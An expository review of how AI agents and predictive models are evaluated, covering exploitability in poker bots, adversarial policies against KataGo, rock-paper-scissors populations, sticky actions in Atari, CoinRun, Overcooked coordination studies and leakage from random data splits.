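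Rock-paper-scissors is a small example, scored as one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25 points a round, because an opponent who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter of them. Exploitability is 1 for always playing rock and 0 for choosing evenly at random. A test against a random opponent cannot detect these differences, because every strategy averages zero against random choices.

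Computing a best response is much harder in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition can have more than 10^160 decision points, so the organisers ranked programs by their match results. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before the cards are dealt, and the other player must bet half as much. Players alternate between these roles, so a program that folds every hand at its first chance loses an average of 750 thousandths a hand. In 2016, the winner of each match between the top three programs won by less than 24 thousandths a hand.

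Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to estimate a lower bound on a program's exploitability without computing a best response. Their method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against the program but has access to its strategy, so it can look up how likely the program would be to fold, call or bet with any given hand.

The method starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,225 hands its opponent could hold, which are the possible pairs from the 50 cards hidden from the method. After each action by the opponent, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the opponent would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the opponent bets 80% of the time with one hand and 20% with another, a bet quadruples the first hand's probability relative to the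 second's.

When its own turn comes, the method works out its chance w of holding the winning cards at the end, by going through every way the remaining cards could fall. It then compares its options on the assumption that nobody will bet again. Folding is worth 0. If the pot holds P chips and staying in costs c more, calling is worth

w × P − (1 − w) × c

A bet of b further chips may also make the opponent fold. If it would do so with probability f, and the method would win with probability v against the hands that stay in, the bet is worth

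f × P + (1 − f) × (v × (P + b) − (1 − v) × (c + b))

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, and the method can stay in without betting and has a 40% chance of winning. Not betting is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Now suppose a bet of 10 chips would make the opponent fold 60% of the time, but the method would win only 25% of the time against the stronger hands that remain. The bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 chips, so the method bets.

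The opponent takes the option with the highest value, or folds if no option is worth more than 0. Its average winnings over many thousands of hands give a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more against the program on average than the best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that had entered the competition, including those that came second and third in 2016, but not the winner. With its most effective settings, their method won between 3,302 and 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They concluded with 97.5% confidence that each program would lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand to an opponent playing the best response to it. That is over four times what the program would lose by folding every hand, and more than 130 times the largest margin in the matches between the top three.

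Most of the loss came from a shortcut these programs shared. Each treated similar hands as identical, worked out a strategy for the resulting smaller game, and applied it to the real one. Local best response made most of its gains with bet sizes that the programs had almost certainly planned for, so the grouping of hands was the main fault. Opponents that used the same shortcut could not easily expose it, which may be why the competition results showed so little sign of the problem.

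Local best response looks only one action ahead, so it can miss a large part of what a best response would win. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a program that always calls. If both players have 200 big blinds, the best response to this program is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything if the hand is more likely than not to win. This earns about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and earned 34. When Lisý and Bowling prevented it from betting in the first two of the four rounds, it earned 49.

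The choice of bets the method can try matters even more. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not group hands but whose strategy covered very few bet sizes. When local best response could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, it lost 536 thousandths a hand, although a full best response with the same options would have won 90. With 56 possible bets in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. A researcher who ran only the first test would not have learned how weak the program was.

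Exploitability also failed to predict who would win a match. Slumbot beat a program called Act1 in the competition, although Act1 had the lowest bound on exploitability of the four entries, at 3,302 thousandths compared with Slumbot's 4,020. The true values could be well above both bounds, so Act1 may not be the less exploitable program. But even exact values would describe each program's results against its best response, and neither program came close to playing the best response to the other.

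### Trained adversaries in Go

Local best response depends on formulas specific to poker and on access to the opponent's strategy for every hand. A learned best response is more general. The researcher keeps the program under test fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train another program to beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough positions to play better than any human. The adversary steered the game towards an unusual ring-shaped arrangement of stones, and KataGo misjudged the safety of a large group until it was too late to save it. The adversary did not play Go well in general. Human experts learned to use the same approach without a computer's help.

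A single rating cannot represent these results. Under the Elo formula, a program that beats a superhuman player 97% of the time is far stronger than that player and should easily beat humans. The adversary's success depended on a blind spot in one opponent, KataGo, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. Those games evidently gave it too little practice with the positions that exposed this blind spot, since neither side had a reason to create them.

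In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: extra training on hand-built positions of the dangerous kind, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original one.

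An old attack is a poor test of a repaired program because the developers had that attack in mind when they repaired it. A fairer test is to train a new adversary against the repaired version. Like local best response, this gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. If the new adversary fails, the program may be sound, or the adversary may have needed more training.

### Scoring the average and the worst result

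Training a new adversary for every program takes a lot of computation. A less demanding remedy is to keep a varied collection of opponents and record a program's worst result as well as its average. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test, built from 43 programs, most of them entries in two competitions in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a program can see all the previous rounds.

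The game is simple, but a program must trade safety against the chance to win. A program that chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better against a weaker opponent, it has to predict that opponent's next move, but any pattern in its own response gives the opponent something to predict. The collection includes deliberately weak entries, such as one that always plays rock, so a program that predicts well can win by large margins.

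Lanctot and colleagues scored each program by taking its mean result against all 43 opponents and subtracting its largest average loss to any one of them. The table shows some of these scores, in points per match.

| Program | Mean result | Largest loss to one opponent | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
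| Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Boom | 169.1 | 27.9 | 141.2 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random choice | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won the two original competitions, and both score well on either measure. Phasenbott's mean is 63 points higher than Boom's, but it loses heavily to one opponent and its combined score is lower than Boom's. Random choice's largest loss is 9.3 even though its true exploitability is zero, partly because the largest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. Chinchilla 70B, a language model not trained for this game, read the history of the match as text, predicted the opponent's next move and played the move that would beat it.

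Equal weights for the two measures are only one choice, and Lanctot and colleagues accept that other settings may need different ones. A simple model shows what the weights imply. Suppose a share x of a program's future opponents are like its worst one, and the rest are like the average of the collection. Its expected result is

(1 − x) × mean result − x × largest loss

Equal weights give the same ranking as x = 0.5, so they suit a program that will meet its worst opponent in half its matches. Phasenbott would rank above Boom if that share were below about 43%, and PopRL would rank above Iocaine Powder if it were below about a third.

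A program's worst result against a fixed collection of opponents also understates how exploitable it is. Lanctot and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train eight opponents against each of the 43 programs, and took the most successful of the eight. On average, these learned opponents won 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the most successful opponent already in the collection. The existing programs therefore exposed about three quarters of the weakness that training exposed, with much less computation. The learned opponents saw at most the last ten rounds of a match, so a better opponent might have won more.

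An average score across a collection of opponents can also mislead if developers train on the same opponents they test against. Lanctot and colleagues trained a learning program called IMPALA against all 43 opponents in their collection, and it reached a mean of 220 points. They then trained it against only 33 and tested it on the other ten, repeating this for 50 different choices of the ten. Its mean fell to between 120 and 130. Some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar opponents, but a developer relying on the first score would have expected nearly twice as many points. Training the program to identify which opponent it was facing added roughly 11 to 16 points to its score against unfamiliar opponents.

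PopRL, the paper's own proposal, trains for both goals. In some matches it faces a random member of the collection, which teaches it to profit from weak play. In the others it faces a second copy of itself, which is also learning and will exploit any pattern in its play. PopRL came close to Iocaine Powder but did not overtake either of the two winning programs, which were over 20 years old. It had also trained against all 43 test opponents, so its mean of 258 may be too high for the same reason IMPALA's was.

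This approach depends on having good opponents to collect. Lanctot and colleagues could draw on years of work by competitors trying to beat one another, and they point out that another game would need its own set. If no program in the collection can exploit a certain weakness, a player's worst result against the collection won't reveal it. For example, poker programs that all group hands in the same way could all score well against one another despite sharing a weakness.

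### When worst-case strength matters

Some programs will never meet an opponent who studies them, and limiting their worst-case loss is a disadvantage if it worsens their ordinary results. Lanctot and colleagues tested a learning method designed to be hard to exploit, and it lost no more than 20 to 40 points to any opponent in the collection. However, it lost between 5 and 10 points on average, in a field where Greenberg won an average of 288.

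How much protection is worthwhile depends on how common hostile opponents are. Their share can change after release, sometimes because of the program's own weakness. If winning brings money or prestige, people will look for an attack and copy one that works. The attack on KataGo was simple enough for human experts to learn, so publishing it could lead opponents who hadn't known about the weakness to exploit it. Test results from before publication would then no longer reflect the mix of opponents the program faced. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which the opponent is the party with different aims.

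An attacker's access to information also matters. Local best response could look up what a poker program would do with every possible hand. A human opponent sees one hand at a time, and doesn't see the program's cards when somebody folds. Someone with only that information might need a great many hands to find the same faults, so the programs would not necessarily lose 3,180 thousandths a hand to a skilled professional. The risk is greater for a program that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise against it in private for as long as necessary.

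A program can also lose to opponents who aren't looking for its weakness, if the situation that exposes it comes up often. The poker programs grouped hands throughout a game, and local best response won between 407 and 1,048 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the competition entries even when it could only fold or call. An opponent might win part of that by playing sensibly. KataGo misjudged an arrangement of stones that strong players seldom have a reason to build, so its excellent record against them remained a good guide to further games against them.

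The limits that hold for a fixed deployment distribution are not useful for a rare failure of this kind. If a fatal position came up by chance in one game in 100,000, a long series of ordinary games would correctly show a tiny failure rate. An opponent who could force that position at will would make it 100,000 times as common, and the program would lose almost every game.

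## Game agents tested on fixed levels and with artificial partners

If a single-player video game always starts in the same place and runs the same way, an agent can score well by memorising what works. Two-player cooperative games add another difficulty, because an agent must also work well with its partner, and researchers mostly test agents with artificial partners.

### A memorised route through Atari games

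The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets programs play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. A program receives the screen image, picks a joystick action and tries to score points. Hundreds of papers have used the platform. In 2015 a learning program called DQN reached human-level scores in many of the games.

Neither the console nor the emulator, the software that imitates it, had a source of random numbers. Each game always began in the same state, and the same actions nearly always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe the Brute, a program some of them had designed to exploit this.

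The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the score each earned. Working back from the ends of the branches, it calculates the highest score it can reach from each point in the tree. It then plays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action that starts a new branch. If the new branch scores higher, the Brute follows it from then on. It needs to try an action only once at each point, because the result will be the same next time.

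The Brute's tree also stores the screen images, but these add no information in a game where the same actions always produce the same images. The Brute does not need to detect where an enemy is or which way it is moving. According to Machado and colleagues, a 2015 comparison found that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, called sticky actions, gives the emulator a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action therefore starts a third of a frame late on average, or about six milliseconds. A program that reacts to the screen can correct for this, but a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. The chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

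Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games, with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each. The table shows their average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, exact actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
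| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the exact emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it scored a tenth as much as DQN in Asterix and about a fifth as much in Space Invaders. An older learning method, Sarsa(λ), lost between 1% and 19% of its score, so sticky actions did not make the games much harder for programs that react to the screen. In the other three games, the Brute already scored lower than DQN on the exact emulator. The 2015 comparison used a different evaluation procedure, which may be why the Brute did much better in it.

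Adding randomness only at the start of a game is a weaker remedy. Some researchers made programs wait for a random number of steps before playing, or started them from positions in human games. The game is still predictable after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute continue to do well. Replacing some of the program's actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump can take the character off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, a program can usually prevent this by releasing the joystick before the character lands.

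In 2018 Google researchers made sticky actions the default in Dopamine, a software package for reinforcement learning research. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared four learning programs under this default and under the settings of their original papers, none of which used sticky actions. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the original settings, but IQN led under the new ones. In Space Invaders the order stayed the same. Castro and colleagues also changed when a game counts as finished and how often the programs explore at random, so sticky actions may not have caused the reversal. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still used sticky actions, on a set of 26 Atari games.

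### Levels the agent has not seen

Sticky actions vary a game's timing but not its map. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorising particular mazes. At the time, most researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training.

Cobbe and colleagues built a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they were not trained on, which testing on the training levels does not reveal. The agent runs from left to right past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a coin at the far end. The program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep some for testing. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, all for the same number of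 steps.

The ninth agent, which had unlimited levels, played about two million of them during training. If the other agents' games lasted about as long, the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels scored substantially worse on unseen levels than on seen ones. The gap narrowed as the number of levels grew but was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on the test levels.

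Testing on unseen levels also showed developers which changes help. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and tried several standard methods for reducing memorisation, such as covering parts of the image with coloured blocks. Those methods helped, but making the agent's actions partly random during training helped more. A developer who tested agents only on their training levels would have had little reason to adopt any of these changes.

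*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Cobbe and other researchers at OpenAI, extended this approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Researchers commonly train an agent on the first 200 levels of each game and test it on the full range of levels, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* did. The CoinRun results suggest that 200 levels are few enough to leave a large gap between training and test performance, which makes it easier to distinguish agents that have learned the game from those that have learned only its training levels.

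These tests draw their levels from the same generator as the training levels, so a kind of hard level barely affects the score if the generator rarely produces it, even if human designers use it often. Cobbe and colleagues cite a study by Justesen and others in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had produced their training levels.

### Cooking with copies and with people

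Overcooked is a video game in which players share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made a simplified two-player version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens, with names such as Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and each poses a different coordination problem.

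A common way to train an agent is self-play, in which it practises with a copy of itself. This has produced very strong players of competitive games, where a weaker opponent's mistakes only help the agent. Carroll and colleagues argue that a partner's mistakes can hurt the agent in cooperative games, and illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent makes the choice that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human errs. The agent in the cooperative game makes the choice that would earn both players 8 points if the human played well, but it gets only 1 when the human errs.

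They tested this in Overcooked with a human proxy model, a program trained to imitate human players and used in place of people. For each kitchen, they split 12 to 17 recorded games played by pairs of people into two groups and trained one model on each group. Some of the agents trained with the first model as their partner, while the second model served only as a test partner.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test model. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the test model was a weaker player than the copies. But an agent trained with the test model scored much higher with it than the self-play agents did, and its score shows roughly what was achievable. Agents trained with the first human model came closer to that score than the self-play agents did.

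Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than both types trained only with other agents. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. Their advantage was smaller than when the test model was their partner.

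The researchers suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one kitchen, self-play agents acted as if all movement would go either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way. People can learn to work around such a habit during a game, but the proxy model cannot. If this explanation is right, tests with a proxy model overstate how badly a rigid agent will do with people.

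### How agents exploit a proxy model

A proxy model can also make an agent look better than it is. Like other policies copied from recordings, the model may act arbitrarily in situations the recordings lack. An agent that trains with it for millions of steps will keep any behaviour that earns points, including behaviour that depends on those arbitrary actions. Suppose the recorded players seldom blocked each other, and the model happens to step aside whenever an agent walks straight at it. The agent can learn to walk straight ahead, and will then get stuck in front of a person who stands still.

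Testing with a second model exposes habits that depend on the peculiarities of the first. Even two models made from the same pool of games can differ enough for this to matter. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the first model and paired it with the second, it sometimes got stuck in loops and did much worse than when it had an accurate model of its partner. But a second model will not expose habits that exploit faults the two share, and they may share many because the same method produced both. Carroll and colleagues propose recording people as they play with the trained agent and retraining the model on those games. DAgger uses the same idea, collecting the situations that a policy creates.

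A high team score can also hide an unequal division of work. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, studied games in which players share a reward but each is penalised for its own effort. They measured free-riding as the difference between the two players' penalties. A standard training method often produced pairs in which one agent left much of the effort to the other. The agent that does less may fail with a partner who expects it to contribute. Carroll and colleagues similarly found that, in one Overcooked position, the trained agent let the human model do most of the hard work.

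To discourage agents from relying on their partners' effort, Qu and colleagues train each agent as if its partner might do somewhat worse than usual. An agent that relies on its partner loses the most if the partner stops working, so this training encourages it to do some of the work itself. In their experiments, agents trained this way worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners.

### What the original kitchens measure

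An agent can fail with a new partner because the two follow incompatible conventions, like drivers from countries that use opposite sides of the road. It can also fail because the partner leads it into situations it never practised, even if the right action there doesn't depend on a convention. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the original Overcooked kitchens mostly measure the second kind of failure.

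To separate the two, they trained ten agents independently by self-play and paired each with the others. They then trained ten more, but at ten points during training they had these agents play one another and saved every tenth situation from those games. Each agent still practised only with itself, but started its games from the saved situations. It could therefore get used to situations that other agents create without learning those agents' conventions.

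| Kitchen | With itself, usual starts | With other agents, usual starts | With itself, varied starts | With other agents, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Agents trained from the usual starting states lost more than half their score in two Overcooked layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, when they played with agents they had not trained with. Training from varied starting states more than doubled those scores. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing whether agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers' version, OvercookedV2, limits what each player can see and hides information such as the current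 recipe from some players, so that partners have to interpret each other's behaviour. Agents trained in a wide range of situations still coordinated poorly in it.

The table supports the argument most clearly in Forced Coordination, where varied starts removed nearly all of the gap in score between familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Coordination Ring, 71 points of the 118-point gap remained, and in Counter Circuit, 44 of 104. Unfamiliar conventions and situations missing from the saved games could each account for some of the remaining gap.

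Carroll and colleagues had considered the same explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. One of their agents made a new plan after every move, so unfamiliar situations should not have caused it trouble. Yet it also did much worse with the human model. They observed that it planned as if its partner would move optimally, while human play was much slower. Unfamiliar situations and wrong assumptions about the partner can both cause failures, and an experiment without human players can't show how much each contributes when the partner is a person.

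Pairing agents with one another is itself a proxy for testing them with people, and it can miss failures that occur with people. In the Cramped Room kitchen, agents scored almost as well with one another (257) as with themselves (259). But when Gessler and colleagues played there with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, some agents stopped making progress once a human left plates on several counters. The agents all played in much the same way, so none of them put the others in that situation.

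### User studies in 2025 and 2026

Later user studies allow a direct comparison between proxy models and people. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called GOAT with partners chosen to expose its weaknesses. A similar method had found faults in Go programs, but a partner rewarded for lowering a team's score can do so just by refusing to cooperate.

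GOAT trains an agent by searching for partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 200 points with its copy and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140. A partner that stands in a corner scores zero with both, so its regret is zero and the search does not select it. A fixed model trained only on examples of cooperation generates the partners, which prevents them from learning to sabotage the game.

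When paired with a human proxy model, GOAT scored significantly higher in both test kitchens than GAMMA, an earlier method that had held the record in tests with people. Chaudhary and colleagues then had 40 people play with GOAT and five other agents. In the more complex kitchen, where players could choose between two ingredients, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's. The researchers suspect that both agents were close to the highest possible score there, but the study could also have missed a modest difference because it had so few players.

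In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, nearly all of which train and test agents in the same kitchen. They trained their own agent, CECP, with a range of partners in computer-generated kitchens that did not include the original five.

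In the user study, 73 people each played six short games in one of two original kitchens, each game with a different agent, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five agents, four of which had trained in the kitchen being played. Players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had also scored highest with the human proxy model. In both studies, an agent that did well with the proxy model also did well with people, but people's scores in Counter Circuit did not confirm the lead GOAT had with the proxy model.

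Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 generated kitchens that were new to every agent tested. Years of tests in familiar kitchens had not revealed this failure because they never changed the kitchen. CECP's success in the original kitchens is also evidence that generated levels can prepare an agent for ones that people designed. This evidence is limited because the generator mainly moved the onions, pots and delivery points and rotated the kitchen, and other hand-made kitchens might differ from the generated ones in ways that the original five do not.

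### Unit tests for unusual partners and situations

User studies have trouble detecting rare failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) reports that in preliminary trials with real players, people's play varied so much that measuring an agent's robustness would have required huge samples. The researchers instead borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. These are short checks that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the correct one. The inputs include odd cases that might not come up in ordinary use for months.

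Knott and colleagues began by listing unusual situations and partners. A finished soup might be sitting on a counter, or the agent might be holding something useless. The partner might block the way to the onions, act at random or stop moving because the player has left the keyboard. The researchers turned the items into specific positions in which a person could easily see what the agent should do, and dropped the few for which they could not create such positions. They also watched trained agents and played with them to find more weaknesses.

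In one test, the partner is already holding a dish and the agent is in the best place to fetch an onion for a pot that needs one. The counters hold more objects than usual. The agent passes if it picks up an onion and puts it in the pot within the time limit. Small differences in position can change what a trained agent does, so Knott and colleagues made several versions of each test, ran the agent 50 times and recorded how often it passed.

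Each agent had unit test scores and a mean reward, which was its average score with 20 partner models it had not trained with. Some agents had started their practice games from situations taken from games between people. This raised their unit test scores, but their mean reward stayed the same or fell, depending on which kind of partner they had trained with. A developer who looked only at mean reward would have seen no reason to keep this change to the training.

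Gessler and colleagues later found that varied starts greatly improved agents' scores with unfamiliar partners. The reason for the difference may be that Gessler and colleagues took their starting situations from games between agents like those in the test, while Knott and colleagues took theirs from games between people and then tested the agents with models.

Mean reward also overstated the benefit of one training method. Half of the 20 test partners were models that imitated recordings, and half were planning programs with human-like limitations, such as slow reactions. Agents trained with the same mixture earned a much higher mean reward than agents trained only with imitation models, but did about equally well on the unit tests. Knott and colleagues think this was most likely because the training mixture matched the test partners. The two measures agreed for some changes, such as training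 with several imitation models instead of one, which improved both.

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the unit tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues also ran a hand-designed planning program, which passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations and 95% of those with unusual partners. It also passed 75% of a third group, meant to require memory of a partner's earlier behaviour, even though it had essentially no memory. A high score in that group is therefore weak evidence that an agent can remember and adapt.

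The suite weights each situation by how many tests its designers wrote for it, not by how often it arises in play. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a higher unit test score is worth a lower mean reward.

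## Predictive models re-tested on later data and in other places

Predictive models can memorise their training data, just as game agents can memorise their training levels. A predictive model might estimate which patients will fall ill, or find wheat heads in a photograph of a field. Developers usually train the model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Most divide the records at random, a method known as a random split.

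Splitting a dataset at random into training and test parts works well when the records are unrelated, but many datasets contain linked records. A drone filming a street takes dozens of almost identical frames. If a random split puts 80% of the frames in the training part, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is there too. A model can then find the cars in the test frame by memorising where they were in the neighbouring one, so its score doesn't measure whether it could find cars in a different street. Records from the same patient, hospital or district cause the same problem.

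Two other kinds of split avoid this. A time split trains the model on earlier records and tests it on later ones. A group split puts all the records of a patient, hospital, video or district on the same side. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises researchers to choose the grouping by asking what will be new when the model goes into use. A model that will diagnose new patients from eye scans should not train on one of a patient's eyes and be tested on the other. That split is fair if doctors will use the model to predict the state of a patient's second eye after scanning the first.

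Repeating a random split many times does not expose the error. Every repetition puts linked records in both the training and test sets, so the scores are similar but all of them are too high. Grouping linked records also shows how little evidence a large dataset may contain. Baygin and colleagues point out that 10,000 images from three hospitals provide only three trials of how a model performs in an unfamiliar hospital.

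### How much random splits inflate scores

In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) compared random and structured splits on photographs of wheat fields. They set aside the Asian regions as a final test and divided the other regions' images both ways into a training set and a validation set, which developers use to check a model as they build it. For the structured split, they used an image-recognition program to measure how similar the photographs were and kept each cluster of similar photographs in the same set. They did the same for drone footage and for microscope images of blood cells, keeping frames from the same video together where they knew the source.

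The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. All are for the same small model with ordinary training.

| Images | Random split, validation | Random split, test | Structured split, validation | Structured split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 80.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Drone footage | 38.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
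| Blood cells | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.5 |

On the wheat images, the structured split lowered the validation score by 10 points but changed the test score by only one. The model performed about as well as before, but its developers had a more realistic estimate of its performance. The remaining 7.5-point gap between the two scores probably reflects differences between fields in Asia and those in the other regions, which no split of the other regions' images could reveal.

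The researchers work for a company and tested their own method, and they report single values without margins of error. Their results also show that inflated scores can still identify the better model. On the wheat images with the random split, a larger model scored 82.5 to the small one's 80.0 in validation and 70.0 to 61.5 in the test. The validation scores greatly understated the larger model's lead, which was 2.5 points in validation and 8.5 in the test.

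A much broader study, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), found a smaller effect. Roth measured how various testing mistakes change a model's AUC across 2,047 tabular datasets, each with two possible outcomes to predict. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

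To measure the effect of time order, Roth looked for datasets with dates, then repeatedly trained models on earlier rows and tested them on later ones. The first rounds have little training data, which lowers the score regardless of time order. Roth therefore ran a control with the same training set sizes but shuffled rows, and took the difference between the two results as the effect of time order.

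The shuffled version scored 0.023 higher on average on the 14 datasets outside the currency markets whose data had a genuine order in time. The difference was −0.006 on 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no usable pattern over time, and 0.002 on 23 datasets with columns that only looked like dates, such as hours worked per week. Roth concluded that random splits are adequate for typical benchmark datasets without time structure.

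These findings are compatible with the wheat results because a random split inflates scores only to the extent that records are linked or conditions change. Photographs from the same field are nearly copies of one another, while most of Roth's tables hold unrelated rows. People who publish tables often remove the columns that identify patients or customers, so Roth could test the effect of grouping on only one dataset. Even among the 14 dated datasets, the effect was positive in only 57%, but it reached 0.12 in a sample of credit-card transactions, where fraudsters change their methods. The average of 0.023 is therefore a poor guide to any one dataset. It is also not comparable with the full 18.5-point gap in the wheat experiment, because most of that gap would remain a mixture of two causes. The 10-point fall in the validation score is a closer counterpart, though it is also on a different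 scale.

In the same study, choosing a model by its test score distorted the results more than ignoring time order did. When Roth picked the best of ten model configurations on the test data, the reported AUC was on average 0.040 higher than for a configuration chosen at random and tested properly. Roth estimates that luck accounted for about 90% of this difference in datasets of around 1,900 rows, the typical size. In datasets of 100,000 rows, a difference of 0.035 remained, but nearly all of it came from real differences in quality between the models. That estimate assumes that changing a model's random starting point never changes its true quality.

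### When the split changes the ranking

Randomly splitting linked records between training and test data raises the scores of models that memorise more than those of other models, which can mislead a buyer comparing them. Roth tested this by copying test rows into the training data. A decision tree, which can keep adding yes-or-no questions until it fits every training row exactly, gained far more than logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. With a duplication rate of 5%, the tree's AUC rose by 0.011 more than logistic regression's. With 30%, the difference was 0.064, so a tree that was really 0.05 worse would have scored higher.

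*CityRep* (2026) compares 11 ways of describing places in eight cities, using them to predict quantities such as population, economic output and surface temperature. For the main test, the researchers divided each city into a grid of 10 by 10 blocks and kept whole blocks out of training. Splitting the data randomly instead gave higher scores for most models and quantities.

The inflation was largest for quantities measured at closely spaced points. London has 266,183 population cells but only 2,977 cells for economic output, so a population cell chosen at random for the test nearly always has a training cell close by. Random splits especially raised the scores of some models that use a place's coordinates, since these models can fill in a missing cell from its neighbours. The researchers report that random splits also changed the ranking of models. The random ranking is still useful to a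 planner who has measurements throughout a city and wants to fill small gaps, because that task requires a model that can estimate a cell from its neighbours.

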